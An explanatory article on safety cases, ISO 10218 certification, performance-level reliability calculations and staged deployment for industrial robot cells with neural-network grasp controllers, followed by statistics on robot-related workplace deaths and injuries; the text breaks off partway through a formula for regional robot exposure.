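# Safety cases, certification and staged deployment for industrial robots and learned controllers

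## What are a safety case, certification and staged deployment?

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools through varied motions. Many are strong and fast enough to kill, so the maker and the factory that installs one have to show that it is acceptably safe for people to work near. The usual way to show this is certification, a formal finding by the maker or an outside body that a product meets a standard or legal requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Staged deployment means first using a machine in a few restricted places, then widening its use as evidence comes in.

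Safety cases and staged deployment become more important when a robot runs on a learned controller, which is software that chooses the machine's actions based wholly or partly on training data. Standards for industrial robots developed around machines that repeat a program written by an engineer. These standards are harder to apply to a trained network, so engineers have turned to safety cases, which regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms were already using.

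### A robot arm in a factory cell

In an imaginary robot cell built from ordinary parts, an arm picks metal castings out of a bin and sets them on a conveyor. A fence surrounds the arm, and workers bring fresh bins through an opening covered by a light curtain (a row of light beams). A camera photographs the bin, and a neural network trained on earlier pictures and grasps returns a position and angle for the gripper. Conventional software then works out the joint movements.

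A hazard is anything in the cell that could hurt someone. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, lists hazards that apply to the example. The arm can strike a worker or crush a hand against a post, and a failing gripper can throw a casting. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), its law on machinery, has officials weigh both when they judge a category of machine, along with the number of people affected and their chances of avoiding the harm. A heavy arm swinging in an empty cell is therefore a serious hazard that poses little risk, but the risk grows the more often a worker carries in a bin.

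In incident records, exposure is the amount of operation against which engineers count incidents. If the cell runs 16 hours a day for 250 days a year, its annual exposure is 4,000 hours. If a worker steps through the opening four times on each of those days, the cell also has 1,000 encounters with people a year, which is the better measure of exposure for the risk of striking a worker.

When someone breaks a beam of the light curtain, a logic unit cuts power to the motors and brakes hold the arm. Stopping on entry is a safety function, meaning that its failure would immediately raise the risk of harm. Setting castings straight on the conveyor is not a safety function, because a crooked casting doesn't injure anyone. The standards grade the reliability of safety functions in "performance levels". The arm's safe state is the condition the stop brings it to, here standstill with power removed.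 In the monitored standstill that OSHA describes for some shared workspaces, the motors instead keep their power, sensors continue to check for the worker, and any movement triggers an immediate stop.

All of this holds only within an operating domain, meaning the places, tasks, people and conditions for which someone has approved the system. The cell's domain might be two known types of casting, dry and unpainted, under the cell's own lamps, with trained workers at the opening. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically the same in a retirement home as in a factory, although its hazards and the remedies for them differ. OSHA's guidance calls for separate risk assessments even for identical arms in one plant, because one may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway.

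Two systems act on the arm's motors. The task controller (the camera, the network and the motion software) determines how the arm grasps. The safety channel is a conventionally engineered path of sensor, logic and stop that does not rely on the learned controller. In a properly separated design, no output of the network can keep the motors running once a worker has broken a sensor beam. Limits on reach can also be independent of the network. For instance, a hard stop on the base joint confines the arm to part of the space it could otherwise sweep, whatever grasp the network outputs. Engineers draw the boundary of that space at the farthest point the arm can travel after the stop acts.

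This separation lets a factory use a network whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Engineers do not have to prove that every grasp is right if they can prove that a wrong one may damage a casting but will not injure anyone. This is a containment argument, the claim that a restricted environment or an independent limit keeps a controller's errors from causing harm. The argument has to cover each hazard separately. The light curtain stops the arm when a person enters, but it does not protect someone outside from a badly gripped casting that flies towards them. Protecting that person requires a strong enough fence or a slow enough arm.

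### Complying with rules and arguing a case

Under a prescriptive regime, a legislature or standards body fixes the measures in advance and an inspector checks the machine against them. In the robot cell, one such rule limits the arm's speed while a programmer stands inside to teach it positions. OSHA gives the limit as 250 millimetres a second. With such rules, the builder knows what to build, and two inspectors will mostly agree on whether the machine complies. Not every such rule is law. For example, OSHA lists R15.06, the American adoption of the international robot standard ISO 10218, as guidance, not as one of its own regulations. In European Union law, conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a machine fulfils the essential health and safety requirements.

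Prescriptive rules can cover only the accidents their writers have in mind. *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (Allison, 1995) cites a figure from the Robens committee, which reviewed British workplace safety law in the early 1970s. Of 270 accidents on 140 construction sites in 1966, only 19% could be attributed to breaches of legislation. The sample is small, old and from another industry, but it suggests that people can still be hurt on sites that comply with the rules.

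A safety case requires the operator to set out what could go wrong, what controls are in place and why the evidence shows that they suffice. The regulator then judges the argument. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes dividing a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can directly support or refute each. For example, "the cell is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, but it can be divided into claims such as "the arm comes to rest before a worker who walks through the light curtain can reach it", which an engineer can check by measuring stopping times and distances.

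The safety case began in the British nuclear industry. *Regulatory reform*, an account by the consultancy Risktec, traces it to a 1965 act. Onshore chemical plants came next, after an explosion killed 28 workers at Flixborough in England in 1974 and a plant released dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976. From 1984, British regulations required manufacturers to write safety reports on their major hazards. Those regulations did not apply offshore. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men.

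Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the government published his report, with its 106 recommendations, on 12 November 1990. Officials had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of the operator, according to the minister's statement in Hansard (1990). Cullen complained that the system gave too little emphasis to auditing how the company managed safety. He also saw a danger that, under heavy prescription, "compliance takes precedence over wider safety considerations" (quoted by Allison). His first recommendation was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

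Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, explained how the offshore safety case went beyond the onshore rules. Barrell then headed the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. An onshore report only had to give certain information, whereas the offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or refuse it. Operators had to reduce risks to the lowest level reasonably practicable. They could decline a precaution if its cost was out of all proportion to the risk, but they had to prove this.

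According to HSE, the new regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and installations had until November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. Operating without an accepted safety case is an offence. The regime spread further after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The European Union based a 2013 directive largely on the British model, and Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* records calls for the United States to move its prescriptive offshore rules in the same direction.

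It is harder to establish how well safety cases work than how widely they have spread. In HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020), the vast majority of survey respondents considered the regime the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore. These are the opinions of people who work under the regime, and they can't substitute for a comparison of accident rates. The reviewers also credited a 2005 reform with making the safety case more than "an academic exercise to satisfy the regulator", which suggests that some earlier cases had been little more than that.

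In practice the two traditions overlap. Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain, and Barrell rejected the idea that everything should be open to negotiation. Robot standards call for a documented risk assessment of each application, which is already a modest argument for safety. A safety case for the castings cell would cite the light curtain's certificate as part of its evidence.

### What changes when the controller is learned

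A robot cell usually endangers only one or two workers at a time, so the reason for borrowing the safety case from the offshore industry is the novelty of the technology more than the scale of a possible accident. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems could hardly rely on standards alone, because validated ones were lacking. Several standards have appeared since, but McDermid and colleagues found in 2024 that they mostly set goals, and that other general frameworks did not provide objective criteria for compliance. They admit that their own method is also imprecise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

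The first difficulty with a learned controller is specifying what it must do. For ordinary control software, engineers write down the requirements and test each one. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a graspable casting looks like, so the developer trains a network on examples of the task instead, and the objectives are, in the words of McDermid and colleagues, "not directly defined". Some verification tools can check a network against a precise specification, but little of a perception task can be specified that precisely.

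A learned controller's behaviour depends on its training examples. If nearly all the castings in the training pictures were dry and a supplier begins to deliver oily ones, the grasps may start to fail even though the code has no errors. A reviewer therefore has to examine the data as well as the program. McDermid and colleagues ask for evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for the task.

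Errors on unfamiliar inputs are hard to predict, even for a network that does well in tests. Some researchers try to prove that small changes to an input do not change the output. A classifier *f* is pointwise robust at an input *x* if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every *y* within a distance η of *x*. If the network sorts photographs into "graspable" and "not graspable", a proof at one photograph guarantees the same classification for every picture within η of it, such as one with slight camera noise. Bloomfield and colleagues object that the choice of η is arbitrary and that the usual measures of distance match human perception poorly. More fundamentally, they object that nobody can list every input the network will receive. Proofs at 10,000 test photographs cover only pictures close to those photographs, and a picture of a casting with an odd reflection may not be close to any of them. Robustness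 also does not imply correctness, because a network can give the same wrong answer for every input within η of *x*.

Some faults in learned systems have nothing to do with learning. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the source code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks and missing checks that could let incorrect but plausible weights (the numbers set during training) into the network. Conventional methods can find such errors if someone applies them to the code around the network.

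Retraining the network to handle a new type of casting may also change how it handles the old types, because the same weights serve both. Test results for the earlier version are then evidence about a controller that the cell no longer uses. Offshore operators face a milder form of this problem. They must obtain acceptance before any material change to an installation, and they review the whole case every five years. A factory might want to retrain every month, so its safety case would need to set out in advance which tests to repeat and who may release the new version.

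None of this affects the light curtain. McDermid and colleagues stress that established principles, such as removing single points of failure, still apply to autonomous machines. The safety case becomes much harder to make if a developer replaces the curtain with a camera and a second network that recognises people, because a learned component then performs the safety function.

### Starting small

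Staged deployment addresses the uncertainty that remains after argument and testing. The developer starts with a few machines in a narrow operating domain and must pass a stage gate before widening the domain or enlarging the fleet. A stage gate consists of the stated evidence and the decision needed to proceed. The castings cell might run for three months with one type of casting while a technician watches from outside the fence. A second type could follow, then nine more cells. Removing the fence so that workers share the space would be a much larger step and might never happen.

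Staged deployment is meant to limit harm while uncertainty is high. An unforeseen flaw will then appear on one supervised machine behind a fence rather than on ten machines at once. Staged deployment is also meant to collect evidence from real bins, which contain dirt, damage and odd reflections that the test pictures lacked.

These purposes conflict. The fence that makes the first stage nearly harmless also keeps out the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to study. Three months of operation behind the fence yield good evidence about dropped castings but almost none about what happens when a worker is close to the arm. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that evidence from trials and experience can support a safety claim by itself, especially once deliberate attacks are considered.

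They also warn against starting trials without a clear idea of the final use, because nobody can judge how much trust a system needs without knowing what it is for. Developers who add safety requirements as they go may produce a design that does not scale or that they cannot deploy at all. Their case was an experimental road vehicle, but the same applies to factory robots. An arm chosen for fenced work may be too heavy and too fast to work beside people, even if it has a clean safety record behind the fence.

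## What must an industrial robot demonstrate before it may run?

In the United States and the European Union, a new robot cell normally starts work without a government inspector's approval. The manufacturer is responsible for the arm, the integrator (the firm that builds the arm into a working cell) for the cell, and the employer for the safety of the people who work around it. All three rely on published standards for what to check and record.

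### From risk assessment to handover

The work starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, a standard for all machinery. The assessor sets out the machine's limits, such as its intended use, its users and the space it needs, and then looks for hazards in every phase of its life. For the castings cell, this includes times when someone has to go in to free a casting jammed in the gripper. The assessor estimates each risk and decides whether it is low enough. If it isn't, ISO 12100 gives an order for reducing it. Design changes come first, such as choosing a slower arm, followed by guards and protective devices, and then warnings and training for whatever risk remains. The assessor repeats the assessment after each change, since a new fence may create a corner in which the arm can trap someone.

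ISO 12100 is too general to determine whether a particular robot is safe. The UK government (2026) classes it as an "A-type" standard, one that provides a framework but does not by itself ensure that a machine meets the legal requirements. Robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which takes precedence over the general ones where they differ. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) divides it into two parts because a robot's hazards vary so much with its use.

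Part 1 is for the manufacturer and covers the arm alone. The standard classes the arm as "partly completed machinery" because it cannot do a job until someone gives it a gripper and a task. The manufacturer has to make the arm strong and stable enough, prevent unexpected start-up, and deal with power cuts and failed components. Someone must also be able to move the arm without drive power, for example to free a trapped worker. The manufacturer measures the arm's stopping time and stopping distance, which the integrator needs to decide where to put the light curtain.

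Part 2 is for the integrator and covers the work from design and commissioning to disposal. Roberta Nelson Shea led the working group that revised the standard and oversees technical compliance at the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) explains that a "robot application" consists of the arm with its gripper, intended use, task program and workpieces. It becomes a "robot cell" once the integrator has safeguarded it, with or without a fence. Only at this stage can anyone assess hazards such as a casting's sharp edges. Many factories buy the parts and assemble cells themselves, and Nelson Shea warns that they may not realise Part 2 then applies to them.

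The integrator validates the finished cell by inspecting it, reviewing the circuit diagrams, taking measurements and testing the safety functions. At the castings cell, a technician would break the light curtain with a rod while the arm swings the heaviest casting at full speed, and measure how far the arm travels before it stops. The stopping time determines how far the curtain must stand from the arm. The technician would also disconnect one of the curtain's two output wires to check that the logic unit detects the fault and prevents a restart.

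At handover, the employer should receive an instruction handbook for the whole cell. According to Nelson Shea, it has to explain the intended use, the limits of the arm's motion, installation, setup for first use and recommended training. The employer then has to keep the cell within those limits, train the workers and maintain the safeguards. If the factory later fits a heavier gripper, the stopping distance measured at validation may no longer be right. Part 1 requires the manufacturer's instructions to state which tests to repeat after a hardware or software change that can affect safety.

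### How reliable is a safety function?

A successful test shows that the stop worked on that day, but the integrator also has to show that it will keep working. The usual standard for this is ISO 13849-1, which grades each safety function by PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would no longer work when needed, so a light curtain that stops the arm for no reason has failed safely.

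The first of the designer's four inputs is the architecture category. Categories B and 1 use a single channel with no self-testing, so one fault can disable the safety function, although Category 1 requires well-tried components. Category 2 adds periodic tests to the single channel. Category 3 generally uses two channels, so that a single fault doesn't disable the function. In Category 4, even a build-up of undetected faults must not disable it.

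The mean time to dangerous failure, MTTFD, describes the components in each channel. Parts that wear out by switching get a figure based on how often they operate. If *B*10D is the number of operations by which 10% of a type of switch have failed dangerously, and *n* is the number of operations a year, then

MTTFD = *B*10D / (0.1 × *n*).

Suppose a switch has a *B*10D of one million and operates only when a worker enters the castings cell, which happens 1,000 times a year. Its MTTFD is 10,000 years, but the standard caps the MTTFD that designers can claim for a channel at 100 years, or 2,500 years in Category 4.

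Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by failure rate, that the system itself detects. At 99% coverage, one dangerous failure in a hundred goes undetected. The remaining input is common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a voltage surge or an overheated cabinet, disables both channels and defeats the redundancy. Designers score their precautions against it, such as separate cable routes, on a checklist and need at least 65 points out of 100.

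A single untested channel with the maximum credit of 100 years has a failure rate of 1 / (100 × 8,760 hours), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. That rate corresponds to performance level c, and because the credit is capped, a better component can't raise the level. To reach level d or e, the designer has to add testing or a second channel.

The table below lists the bands. Its last column applies each band's upper limit to the castings cell, which runs 4,000 hours a year. SIL (safety integrity level) is the grade used in a parallel standard, IEC 62061.

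| Performance level | PFHD | Corresponding SIL | Castings cell at the upper limit: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none | 2.5 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 25 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 83 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 250 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 2,500 years |

A dangerous failure can injure someone only if that person needs the stop before anyone repairs it. But a thousand cells like this one, each at the upper limit of level d, would have about four dangerous failures a year.

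Siemens, which makes industrial controllers, has published a worked example for an emergency stop. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, use it as their reference. The function has three subsystems in series. Detection is the stop button with its monitored wiring, and its PFHD is 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰. Evaluation is the safety controller, with 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor, 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module, or 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ in all. Reaction consists of two contactors, heavy switches that cut power to the motors, with 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The function fails if any subsystem fails, so the designer adds the figures:

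9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

This is well inside level e. For a cell running 4,000 hours a year, it means about one dangerous failure in 34,000 years.

The exact digits should be treated with caution because they depend on the calculation method. For the same equipment, IEC 62061 gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, about 70% higher, mainly because the figure for the contactors rises to 7.30 × 10⁻⁹. The grade is less sensitive to the method, and both results earn the top one used for machinery.

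PFHD also estimates only how often hardware fails at random. It does not include a programmer's mistake in the stop logic, which ISO 13849-1 addresses through rules for writing and testing software, or a light curtain mounted too close to the arm. The calculation suits a neural network poorly. A network doesn't wear out like a contactor, and the same picture will normally produce the same error each time, so its failure rate depends on how often difficult pictures turn up. This is a strong reason to keep the network out of the safety channel.

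### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, numbered 0, 1 and 2. They are unrelated to the architecture categories of ISO 13849-1.

- **Stop category 0:** the safety system removes power from the motors immediately, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest.
- **Stop category 1:** the controls bring the machine to rest under power, and the safety system then removes the power.
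- **Stop category 2:** the controls bring the machine to rest and leave the power on.

The light curtain in the castings cell triggers a category 0 stop. This stop depends on very little equipment, so it is comparatively easy to certify, but a fast arm may swing off its path while the brakes take hold. Category 1 keeps the arm on its path but relies on the motor controls for a moment longer, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power even if the arm is still braking. Category 2 suits a monitored standstill but is not allowed for an emergency stop, which must end with the power off. The emphasis on removing power rests on the assumption that an unpowered machine is harmless, which is false for a walking humanoid robot because it would fall over.

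### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO published the current edition of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Much of the new text states explicitly what the 2011 edition only implied. Nelson Shea says that Part 1 used to require just a few safety functions and now requires more than 20, so every manufacturer has gaps to fill. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

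The old edition set one grade, level d with a Category 3 architecture, for almost every safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now gives a default for each function. A protective stop, such as the one the light curtain triggers, needs level d, while an emergency stop needs only level c. The lower grade makes sense because an emergency stop is a back-up that works only if someone reaches the button, whereas the light curtain has to work every time a worker walks in. The Siemens example is therefore two grades above the default. A designer may depart from a default but has to justify doing so with a more comprehensive risk assessment.

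Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot must meet all three of these limits:

- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less;
- the tool end cannot move faster than 250 millimetres a second;
- the arm cannot exert more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg load.

Every other robot is Class II, which should include the vast majority, according to IBF Solutions. The limits apply to what the arm can physically do. A large arm that software slows to 250 millimetres a second is still Class II, because the software might fail.

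The safety functions of a Class I robot need only level b, on the reasoning that such a weak machine can do little harm. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), who work at Inail, Italy's public insurer against workplace accidents, analysed the final draft in *New standards for industrial robots* and point out a difficulty for integrators. Suppose a protective stop has to halt both the arm, at level b, and a gripper whose own stop is at level c. Together they form a chain that cannot be better than level b. If the gripper holds a blade, the application may well need a higher level. The integrator can add an independent external safety function or ask for a better-built arm. A cheap, weak robot may therefore create extra work for the integrator, and Ferraro and colleagues want research into when a Class I robot is the safer choice.

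The new rule is slightly less strict for Class II robots. A designer can now reach the required level d with a Category 2 architecture if the PFHD stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. The old rule allowed only two-channel Category 3 designs.

The standard now covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. In a modern robot, the speed limit that protects a worker may be a software setting, so an intruder could disable that safeguard by changing the setting, without touching the machine.

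The revision also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It covers three methods: a worker guides the arm by hand, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, or the robot limits its force so that contact does not injure. The limits on force and pressure are now in Part 2. Replacing a harmless arm's foam suction cup with a knife makes it dangerous, so ISO now calls only applications collaborative and has dropped the term "collaborative robot".

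### Where the standard does not apply

ISO 10218 is for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Part 2's exclusions include service robots, consumer products, medical and military uses, and machines that lift or carry people (ISO, 2025). The standard therefore stops covering an arm certified for a factory when its owner moves it into a shop open to the public, even if the arm is unchanged.

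The standard also leaves out some hazards inside factories, including explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as molten metal. It therefore covers a cell that picks up cold castings but not all the hazards of one that pours molten metal. If a robot arm rides on a mobile platform, the standard covers the arm but not the hazards of driving around. Developers of learned controllers are often interested in settings with mobile machines or members of the public nearby, where they have to look for other standards or make their own safety argument.

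### What is voluntary and what is law

In the United States, federal safety law applies mainly to employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. They must also follow OSHA's regulations on guarding machines and on locking off power during maintenance. The steps in ISO 10218 are not legally binding, and manufacturers can sell an industrial robot without approval from a federal agency. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade association, publishes the current edition of R15.06, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Parts 1 and 2 correspond to the two parts of ISO 10218. Part 3, on the use of robot cells, is an American addition that A3 released in January 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). It covers employers, for whom ISO 10218 sets no requirements.

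Although R15.06 is voluntary, OSHA can use a consensus standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, and a customer can require R15.06 in a purchase contract. An employer who ignores the standard breaks no rule by that alone, but will find it harder to defend the cell's safety after an accident.

European law places duties on the manufacturer and integrator before the sale. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires a risk assessment, a technical file and compliance with essential health and safety requirements. The arm's manufacturer supplies a declaration of incorporation, telling the buyer that the arm may not enter service until the finished machine complies. The integrator then signs a declaration of conformity for the whole cell and attaches the CE mark. For a conventional cell, the integrator normally does this without an outside body. Separate legislation requires employers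 to provide safe equipment and train the people who use it.

Following ISO 10218 remains voluntary in Europe too. But a machine that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one listed for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Listing the 2025 editions took a year and a half. IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal* traces the delay to a copyright dispute, which followed a 2024 court ruling that the public must have free access to harmonised standards. During the delay, manufacturers were legally required to take account of the state of the art, which the new edition described better, but only the old edition carried the presumption.

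The listing came on 7 September 2026, through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). The decision also repeals the entire list on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. The regulation keeps the principle of presumed conformity, but standards need a listing under the new law. It also adds rules for some machines that learn.

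### Is the file a safety case?

By the time a conventional cell starts work, its builders have a risk assessment, PFHD calculations, circuit diagrams, test records and a handbook. A safety case would need nearly all of these as evidence, but it would also need an argument that the cell is safe enough, which the file mostly lacks. The file shows that the integrator applied ISO 10218 and that the cell passed its tests. The committee that wrote the standard largely worked out why this makes the cell safe enough. The integrator has to give its own reasons mainly in the risk assessment and where it departs from a default.

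Offshore operators had to convince a regulator who could refuse their safety case, but European authorities usually ask to see a machine's technical file only if they have cause. The employer may never see the file either, since the integrator has to hand over the instructions but not the full file. So the employer, who is best placed to notice that the cell's use has gradually changed, may not know what the original assessment assumed.

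This is reasonable for a conventional cell. Thousands of factories run similar arms, and each would gain little by arguing from scratch that a light curtain and two contactors can stop one. The castings cell can use the same kind of file despite its neural network, as long as its containment argument holds. But if safety depends on the network being right, the performance levels can't be used to grade the evidence.

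## How do industrial robots injure people, and how often?

According to published counts, industrial robots kill one or two workers a year in the United States and about three a year in South Korea. Victims have usually approached the machine to repair it, clear a jam or look for a fault. Minor injuries are far more common and have more varied causes, including lifting and falls. Almost no sources report how many hours robots ran or people spent near them, so the hourly risk of working near a robot is largely unknown.

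### Deaths and serious injuries in the United States

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counts 41 deaths over those 26 years. Layne, who works at the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each matching account to confirm that a robot was involved. Thirty-two of the deaths happened in manufacturing, and 34 involved stationary robots. According to the accounts, a robot moving under its own power hit or trapped the worker in 32 of the 41 deaths.

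Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 deaths. The true number may be higher, because many early accounts were very short. The task is recorded for 17 of the 24, and in 12 of those it was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance was recorded in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, and Layne thinks fuller record-keeping may explain part of the increase.

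Investigations of individual deaths give more detail. In 1984 a worker entered a die-casting cell without switching off the robot, and the back of the machine pinned the worker against a fixed pole. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC, 1985) judged that the safeguard probably worked less well against deliberate entry than against accidental entry. Neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the pole as a hazard. In January 2001 a robot on an injection-moulding machine struck a 29-year-old worker on the head. According to ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, the worker had recently changed a mould, and Layne adds that the worker was looking for tools used in the job. Another worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted.

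In all these cases the machine still had power. ISHN also describes an employer who thought locking off the power was unnecessary, because opening the cell's gate stopped the robot and anyone inside would notice the gate closing. The person inside then depends on hearing the gate and on a colleague checking the cell before pressing start.

The total of 41 depends heavily on what counts as a robot death. According to ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics*, an earlier NIOSH search of the same census found 61 between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more deaths in a period two years shorter. Layne believes that 41 is an undercount because the search would miss an account that calls the machine a "manipulator". Keyword searches can also return irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "Robot" include a worker who died of natural causes in 2023. NIOSH still cited Layne when it updated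 its overview page, *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), in October 2026.

The best national source on injuries that workers survive is OSHA's file of severe injury reports, which employers must submit after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs. Because so many people lost fingers, the paper recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot. A light curtain with beams spaced to detect a whole body may miss a hand.

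### South Korea and Japan

South Korea had 932 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2020, the highest density in the world and more than seven times the global average. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. The robot crushed or trapped part of the worker's body in 191 of them, and another 134 were collisions. The paper's dates are not fully consistent, since it names 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, but its total is close to the 355 casualties, including 29 deaths, that official statistics recorded from 2011 to 2020 (Asia Business Daily, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*).

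About one in 12 of those casualties died. This high share suggests that the Korean figures mostly cover serious accidents and miss many cuts and bruises.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous area. But they link such behaviour to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines, and criticise employers for leaving these pressures out of their risk assessments. The three assessments they examined, all from electronics companies, listed physical hazards such as moving parts but not stress or how the work was organised.

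A recent death in Japan fits the same pattern. In June 2025 an agency worker at a factory making transport equipment leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig (the frame that holds parts in place) to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker against the jig, and the worker died in January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of fatal accidents (2026).

### Do injuries cluster when people are inside the cell?

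"It's very unlikely for serious injuries to happen during production," says Patrick Davison, then director of standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*. In the Korean data, 46% of the accidents happened during operation, 43% in maintenance and 11% in installation or preparation. But Lee and colleagues explain that the accidents during operation involved abnormal jobs, typically removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, or checking whether the products were in order. Layne would have classed some of these jobs as maintenance, so the two studies' findings are more consistent than their percentages suggest, and both support Davison's claim.

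This is probably because a fence or light curtain keeps people and moving robots apart while production runs smoothly, and people enter when something goes wrong. EHS Daily Advisor gives three examples from the news, in which the workers were installing a robot, dealing with a malfunction and doing periodic maintenance.

There is less evidence about programmers who teach an arm its positions. Layne cites older findings from Japan and Sweden that many injuries happen during programming, setup and testing, but neither Layne nor Lee and colleagues count teaching accidents separately. The records are also vague about where the victim stood, and only 10 of Layne's 41 accounts mention a cell, cage or curtain.

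Minor injuries follow a different pattern. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, the largest set of robot injuries studied so far. Three reviewers read each account to decide whether a robot was involved. In 85% of the claims the worker missed no more than a week of work, and only one claim was for a death. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Contact with an object or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, overexertion (such as straining one's back while loading parts) caused 21%, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%. At least 202 of the injuries happened on or around a robot that had no power.

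More than half of the Ohio accounts omit whether the robot had a cage. Among the rest, 336 claims involved uncaged robots and 150 involved caged ones. Suresh and colleagues also class three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but this does not mean that arms built to work beside people cause most injuries. The category covers applications such as welding, assembly and material handling, and the data begin in 2001, before such arms were common.

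Temporary workers stand out in the Ohio data, as they do in the Japanese case. Agency workers placed in factories made 98 of the claims. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often know the workplace less well and may lack safety training.

These patterns matter for a learned controller even if it has no part in the safety functions. Suppose the arm in the castings cell makes 500 grasps an hour, or two million a year, and one grasp in 2,000 causes a jam that a worker has to clear by hand. That adds 1,000 entries a year to the 1,000 that workers already make to change bins. The light curtain may stop the arm every time, but clearing jams is the kind of work in which people are most often killed.

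### Injury rates when factories adopt robots

Accident records leave out the injuries that robots prevent, such as a back injury a worker might have suffered lifting castings. To account for prevented injuries, researchers compare injury rates across workplaces or regions as robots spread.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, used injury rates that OSHA collected from about 80,000 American workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011, mostly in hazardous industries. The data do not show which workplaces had robots. The researchers therefore estimated exposure to robots for each commuting zone, meaning a local labour market:

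exposure of zone *c* in year *t* = Σ over industries *s* of (share of *c*'s 1990 jobs in *s*) × (US robots in *s* in year *t* ÷ thousands of US workers in *s* in 1990).

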